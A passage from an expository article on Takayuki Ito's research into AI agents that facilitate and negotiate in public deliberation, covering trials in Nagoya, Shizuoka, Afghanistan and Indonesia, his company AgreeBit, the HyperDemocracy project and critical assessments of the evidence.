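Nagoya was by then working on its next long-term plan. Ito sat on the expert panel that advised the city, according to the panel's member list. His group again organised an online discussion, from 1 November to 7 December 2018. People debated five themes for 30 days and then had a week to show which proposals they supported. Human facilitators led two themes, the agent led two, and they shared the fifth.

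| Theme | Facilitator | Participants' posts | Facilitators' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and diversity | Human | 38 | 43 |
| Child care | Human | 35 | 21 |
| Disaster prevention | Agent | 64 | 24 |
| City environment | Agent | 52 | 18 |
| Industry and appeal to the world | Both | 99 | 38 |

The papers on the trial count 432 opinions, including 144 posts by the facilitators. The City of Nagoya's *大規模意見集約システム「HAMAgree（ハマグリー）」によるインターネット大討論会 実施報告*, which uses another name for the system, counts only the 288 posts by participants. The trial had 157 registered users.

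Ito and colleagues concluded that the agent encouraged people to post more. The figures are consistent with this, but each theme had only one kind of facilitation, so people may have posted more because they had more to say about disasters than about human rights. The group could have separated the two effects by running each theme twice, once with a human facilitator and once with the agent. They reported that participants were about equally satisfied with all five discussions, with average scores between 3.2 and 3.7 out of 5, but only 20 people answered the questionnaire, too few to rule out a real difference.

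In a smaller experiment that allowed a fairer comparison, the researchers randomly divided graduate students into two groups without telling them whether their facilitator was a person or a program. The program replied within about a minute on average, while the human facilitators took more than six. The students rated both versions equally as a method of discussion, at 3.68 out of 5. But they found it easier to post with a human facilitator (3.98 against 3.45) and considered the human more necessary to the discussion (4.22 against 3.61).

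The Nagoya trial also involved far fewer people than the millions Ito had in mind. It had fewer participants and posts than the 2013 trial, although it lasted longer. The most popular proposal, better support for speakers of other languages, got ten likes. The city still found D-Agree useful enough to use it again in 2022, when about a third of the 286 participants posted at least once.

### Hamamatsu, Kabul and JST's verdict

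In May 2019 the Shizuoka group used D-Agree for a more divisive subject, the Hamaoka nuclear power plant. They invited randomly selected residents of Shizuoka Prefecture to discuss whether the prefecture should hold a referendum before deciding on a restart. A briefing booklet by Takashi Nakazawa's laboratory at Shizuoka University set out the arguments on both sides, and experts answered questions. The group compared face-to-face discussion, online discussion with the agent, and online discussion without a facilitator, which the Nagoya trials had not included. According to Ito's final report on the project, the formats differed in who took part and in how people's opinions changed.

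The NITech group also worked with the mayor of Kabul to collect opinions on city planning, first in the capital and then across Afghanistan. The work continued online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ito considered it important because men and women in Afghanistan usually hold such discussions separately, but could join the same one on D-Agree. His later studies at Kyoto also covered Afghanistan. In Indonesia, Matsuo's group worked with more than 20 universities on an online symposium about political decisions such as moving the capital.

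In the mid-term evaluation, JST's reviewers found that Ito had met the project's interim goals, and mentioned a successful trial with about 100 people in Nagoya. They hoped that he would extend the database to English and take the system abroad. In the final evaluation, they gave the project an A+ ("outstanding") and judged that it had exceeded its original goals. They praised the research on the structure of discussions and the attention to ethical questions, and hoped that businesses would develop from the work.

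### Posts, honours and a company

Ito also directed NITech's AI research centre from April 2018 until he left for Kyoto in 2020. He was a visiting researcher at AIST's artificial intelligence centre from July 2017 and had a further appointment there from April 2019. He continued to study negotiating agents, working with a laboratory that AIST ran jointly with the electronics company NEC. This work led to an industry consortium on how the AI systems in smart factories could negotiate with each other.

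Ito won the education ministry's Prize for Science and Technology on 8 April 2013 and the JSPS Prize on 10 February 2014, according to his summary of the NEXT project. D-Agree did not yet exist, so neither prize can have been for it.

In 2019 he and Ryuta Arisaka, a researcher at NITech, won the best paper award at PRICAI, a conference on artificial intelligence for the Pacific Rim. Theories of argument usually determine which claims survive the objections to them. Arisaka and Ito pointed out that this does not show whether the person on the losing side has changed their mind, and they defined formal conditions for a change of opinion. Nagoya Institute of Technology's *Award 2019* (2019) also lists a best video award at IJCAI, which Ito connects with D-Agree in his final report.

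In March 2019 Ito founded AgreeBit to turn D-Agree into a business, and became its chief technology officer. Demand for the system from cities and consulting firms had become more than his laboratory could manage. AgreeBit now sells D-Agree for public consultations, company meetings and market research, and advertises it as the only platform of its kind in the world. The company also offers surveys in which AI personas answer in place of people.

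Ito therefore has a commercial interest in the system he studies. AgreeBit's advertising relies on the patent application and the F score from the CREST project, and Ito and his colleagues ran most of the trials that support D-Agree. *Towards Smarter Democracy*, which appeared in the year he founded the company, acknowledges the CREST grant but does not mention AgreeBit. Cities have good reason to want tests by researchers with no connection to the company, although Ito's commercial interest does not make the results wrong.

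## Kyoto University since October 2020

Ito became a professor in the Department of Social Informatics at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Informatics in October 2020. He heads the department's laboratory for consensus informatics (合意情報学). His second CREST project also began in October 2020, and he led it alongside the first for half a year.

In September 2026 the laboratory had eight faculty and staff and 39 students, according to its website, Takayuki Ito Lab. Six were doctoral students, 26 were master's students and seven were undergraduates. Ryuta Arisaka, who shared the 2019 PRICAI award with Ito, was a lecturer. Sofia Sahab, who co-authored most of the group's studies in Afghanistan, was a program-specific assistant professor, a fixed-term post.

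Rafik Hadfi, Shiyao Ding and Jawad Haqbeen, who did much of the research in these years, were not on the September list of members. Each leads a KAKENHI grant listed in Takayuki Ito Lab's *Projects*, so they may still be connected with the group. Haqbeen was at Kyoto University in May 2025, according to *AIとデモクラシー* (2025), a panel programme from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). Ito still counted Hadfi as a member of the laboratory in April 2026.

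Ito lists several outside posts on his Japanese page, 伊藤孝行研究室, including a visiting professorship at NITech and an honorary one at the University of Wollongong. He is an associate member of the Science Council of Japan and remains a director and the chief technology officer of AgreeBit.

### HyperDemocracy

JST funded the second project, HyperDemocracy, under a CREST programme on trustworthy AI. For this programme, JST chose five projects from 41 applications in 2020 and seven more in the next two years. Ito's budget of ¥387 million was the largest of the 12, according to JST's *研究領域「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025).

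In D-Agree, one agent leads a discussion among people. HyperDemocracy puts many agents into a social network, where they speak for individual users, mediate between them and propose agreements. Suppose 5,000 residents are discussing a new bus route, and one of them has no time to read the posts. She tells her agent that she must reach the hospital by nine and does not mind changing buses. The agent could follow the discussion for her, object if someone proposed a later first bus, and show her any compromise that emerged.

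With this design, Ito returned to the approach of his thesis, in which every agent represented one person. In the thesis, users entered their preferences themselves, but an agent in a public discussion has to learn them through conversation.

The group built a prototype called X-Agree in 2021, largely from D-Agree's parts. Each participant has a personal page where they can talk with a personal agent. In his annual report for 2021, Ito wrote that the group had divided the software into modules, started a fact-checking module, and made the agents work in Slack and Teams. In 2022 the group developed a way for personal agents to draw out their users' opinions and preferences in conversation.

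Two of Ito's partners came from the first CREST project. Tokuro Matsuo, who has since moved to Fujita Health University, ran trials in developing countries and at online conferences. Shun Shiramatsu worked on organising knowledge about social problems and finding facts that could support an agreement. With Ryosuke Kinoshita, he built an agent that used GPT-3, an early large language model, to turn a discussion into search terms. The agent searched for relevant information and posted an extract. Susumu Ohnuma of Hokkaido University led the social scientists, who had to work out how to judge the results.

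Large language models changed the project while it was under way. D-Agree's rule-based agent could say little about the subject of a discussion, whereas a language model can respond to what a participant wrote. In his report for 2023, Ito said that the group had built a better platform than planned and could now concentrate on the main problem of bringing such agents into real public discussions. Ding and Ito also worked on training language models to find points of agreement among diverse opinions. But an agent that can write a good argument can also persuade people, which D-Agree's standard questions were much less likely to do.

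### What counts as a better discussion

Ohnuma's group developed a discourse quality index, a set of scales for rating what people say in a discussion. Political scientists had earlier used such an index to rate parliamentary debates on, among other things, whether speakers gave reasons, referred to the common good and treated opponents with respect.

One of the group's test topics was the soil that workers removed from contaminated land after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Japanese law requires the government to find a final disposal site outside Fukushima by 2045. One participant might write, "Nobody here wants that soil." Another might write that Tokyo used the plant's electricity and should take a share of the soil, as long as residents can check the radiation readings. Whether or not the proposal was good, the second comment would score higher because it gives a reason, appeals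 to fairness and considers the people who would live near the site.

The social scientists ran group experiments on the soil problem, including one on how information about the people worst off affects a group's decision. They also applied the index to a real discussion of whether residents should vote on restarting a nuclear plant, probably the one held in Shizuoka in 2019. In 2024 Kazuhito Mori, Ding, Ohnuma and others automated the scoring. They used a language model to generate additional training examples, which greatly reduces labelling by hand. However, the scorer may learn the language model's standard for a good argument and then give high marks to agents that use similar models.

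In JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果* (October 2023), reviewers judged the project broadly on course and praised its trials, especially in Afghanistan. But they asked Ito to clarify what he meant by "better" consensus, how to evaluate it objectively, and what the project's final goals were. They also wanted him to plan his trials more systematically.

The index meets part of this request, because it measures how people talk, and a group can argue politely and carefully and still choose a bad plan. The reviewers' praise came from within the programme, as all 13 were its supervisor and advisers. One of them, Makoto Yokoo, was also Ito's co-author on the early auction research. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field.

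The project's five-and-a-half-year term should have ended in March 2026. Takayuki Ito Lab's *Research* still described it as current in September, perhaps because nobody had updated the text. JST does not appear to have published a final evaluation yet.

### Experiments in Afghanistan

When US forces left Afghanistan in August 2021, Ito's group and a partner company kept their discussion system running. They collected criticism of the situation, requests for advice and reports of practical problems, and passed these to UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for towns and cities. They hid users' names for safety, which protected people from other users but not necessarily from anyone who gained access to the system's records.

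The group also ran experiments in Afghanistan. Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues, including Ito, reported in *Conversational Agents Enhance Women's Contribution in Online Debates* (Scientific Reports, 2023) that women contributed more to a debate when a conversational agent took part. One possible reason is that an agent answers a woman's post as readily as a man's. The result applies to people who could get online and were willing to take part, which excludes many Afghan women. Contributing more also does not necessarily give women more influence over what the participants decide.

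The second study dealt with prejudice between ethnic groups that have a history of conflict. Social psychologists have argued since the 1950s that contact between groups can reduce prejudice under conditions such as equal status and a shared goal. These conditions are hard to arrange in a divided country, so Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, including Ito, tried online contact and published the results in Communications Psychology in 2024. According to JST, prejudice and anxiety about the other groups fell when a conversational agent facilitated the discussion and rose when it did not.

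The rise is as important as the fall because it suggests that simply bringing hostile groups together online can make matters worse. The comparison shows that AI facilitation worked better than none, but a human facilitator might have done just as well. People may also report less prejudice after a friendly discussion and still treat their neighbours as before. Sahab now leads a KAKENHI project to turn theories of group contact into design principles for AI and test them outside the laboratory.

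In 2025 Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito reported that group discussions were more positive with AI facilitation. They measured this with VADER, a program that scores the positive and negative words in a text. Such a measure gives "Great idea, I love it" a higher score than "This road will flood the school", even if the second comment is much more useful to the group. A discussion may therefore score as more positive because people are friendlier or because they have stopped raising problems.

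### Agents that join the discussion

*The Effects of an AI Participant on Online Group Deliberation*, which Ito and Haqbeen presented at a workshop in Montreal in August 2025, is a controlled study with young Afghans. Unlike a facilitator, a participant offers its own opinions, so it can push the group towards a particular outcome. Researchers need a control group to measure this effect, because people often change their minds in discussions without AI.

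In his report for 2024, Ito described trials in Indonesia with 300 to 500 people at several institutions, in which agents with different abilities supported the discussion. Some people changed their opinions, and some agreed with opinions that an agent had put forward. Ito took this as evidence that agents are worth including in a discussion, but it mainly shows that they can influence people. Whether that influence is good depends on whether the agents were right and whether people would have reached the same view without them.

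He also reported that the agents' discussions among themselves discouraged people from taking part. If five agents each reply to a resident's comment and then each answer the other four, the resident gets 25 new posts to read, perhaps within a minute. Limits on how often agents may post would help but would also reduce the advantage of having many agents.

The agents were more clearly useful in brainstorming. Moeka Nomura, Ito and Ding had people work with several agents that played different roles, using the IBIS structure of issues and ideas. The number and variety of ideas increased.

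At a face-to-face workshop in the city of Saga, Shiramatsu and his colleagues used a language model to organise what people said, then added opinions from simulated citizens. The system won the top prize in Japan's Urban Data Challenge 2024, and the group later used it in Nagoya, Odawara and elsewhere. Simulated opinions can remind participants of views that nobody in the room holds, but a city should not count them as public support because no real person has asked to be represented by them.

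### Speaking for citizens

In the abstract of a July 2025 lecture at Mie University, Ito described a trade-off that he hopes to resolve. Agents can reach agreements with extreme efficiency and rationality, but people need to feel that an agreement is their own and makes sense to them. Better agents could ease the trade-off in his thesis between consensus and users' preferences by learning those preferences more accurately. They might not ease the new one, because someone whose agent knows exactly what she wants may still feel she had no part in the decision.

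A serious objection to agents that speak for citizens is that they could all misrepresent people in the same way. Suppose 1,000 citizens have agents, and 480 of them support a plan while 520 oppose it. If the agents misread one in ten people on each side, they report 484 in favour and 516 against, and the plan still fails. If they instead understand all the supporters but mistake one in ten opponents for supporters, they report 532 in favour and the plan passes. This could well happen if most of the agents run on the same language model. Elected politicians also misjudge their voters, but voters can watch and replace them.

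Ito says agents should collect each person's opinions and preferences, pay attention to the person's feelings, and help people reach an agreement that they accept freely. This does not explain how a citizen could tell a good agent from a bad one. The agents could ask permission before accepting a proposal, as BiddingBot did before every bid, but asking more often would save people less time.

In the same abstract, Ito also wrote that agents would work with people to solve existing problems of online politics, such as flaming, fake news, group polarisation and gerrymandering. In his 2023 report, he said he planned to study whether people would really accept AI agents, from an ethical, legal and social point of view, and added that people were starting to accept them.

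### Disagreement, morals and language models

Ito has continued to study agents that deal only with each other. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, which Zengqing Wu and Ito presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, examines a trade-off between consensus and diversity in groups of agents. Agents that agree can act together, but a group that agrees too easily loses other ideas it may need later.

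An animation on the website of Takayuki Ito Lab shows why independent views are valuable. Sixty fictional people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. They are wrong by 23.9 on average, but the mean of their estimates is 100.9 because the high and low guesses nearly cancel out. This works only if their errors are independent. If a shared bias had also shifted every estimate by 20 in the same direction, the mean would be wrong by about 20, and adding more people would not help. Sixty agents that use the same model may share errors in this way. Conformity can be useful for other purposes, however. Zehua Si and Ito reported in 2026 that an adaptive form of it promotes cooperation.

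In several papers he wrote alone, Ito gives agents a sense of morality. He tested the idea on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by betraying the other, so a selfish agent always betrays. In a typical version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

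A simple moral agent might give the other player's payoff 70 per cent as much weight as its own. Cooperating with a cooperative partner is then worth 5.1, compared with 5 for betrayal. If the partner betrays, cooperating is worth 3.5, compared with 1.7 for betrayal. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases. Two such agents get 3 each instead of 1, but the agent's user gets nothing if the other agent is selfish.

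Language models have also changed his work on negotiation. In *From Consensus Theory to LLM Agents*, accepted by the journal Expert Systems with Applications in March 2026, Yihan Dong and Ito studied how agents built on language models can reach consensus on several issues at once. In a related paper they gave these agents fuzzy utility functions. An ordinary utility function needs an exact number for every outcome, while fuzzy methods can treat a price as "cheap" to a degree of, say, 0.7. This helps when people know only roughly what they want, a problem Ito had already tackled in his thesis.

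### Current projects and honours

Ito leads a KAKENHI (A) project on "creative" agreements, which were not among the options at the start. Suppose shopkeepers want a car park on an empty lot and parents want a playground. Each group values its own choice at 8 and the other's at 2. Agents that search only these two options will not find a playground that opens for parking in the evening, which both groups might value at 7. According to his lab, the project will let the set of options change during a negotiation and use deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to find agreements that people would miss.

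FureAI, a joint project with Canada, is for older people who live alone. Its name is a pun on *fureai*, Japanese for friendly contact. The Canadian team studies how to monitor people's physical activity with AI devices, and Ito's team develops conversational agents that help people build social networks and will also give them personal feedback on their health. Some older people may welcome the agents but object to the monitoring, so the project will need to let them accept one without the other.

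The laboratory also works with the Fukushima Institute for Research, Education and Innovation. The institute is in Namie, a town that all its residents had to leave after the nuclear accident. In 2025 Kento Ueda, Ito, Ding and others presented a prototype agent for discussions in Namie, probably as part of this work. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model, so that the model's answer does not depend only on its training.

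The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence gave Ito its achievement award in June 2021, according to 伊藤孝行研究室. Two years later he, Hadfi and Shota Suzuki won the Gregory Kersten best paper award of the journal Group Decision and Negotiation for their 2021 article on D-Agree's facilitating agent. On 7 April 2026 Ito announced that he, Hadfi and Sahab had won the education ministry's Prize for Science and Technology in the research category. It was his second prize of that name, after one in 2013.
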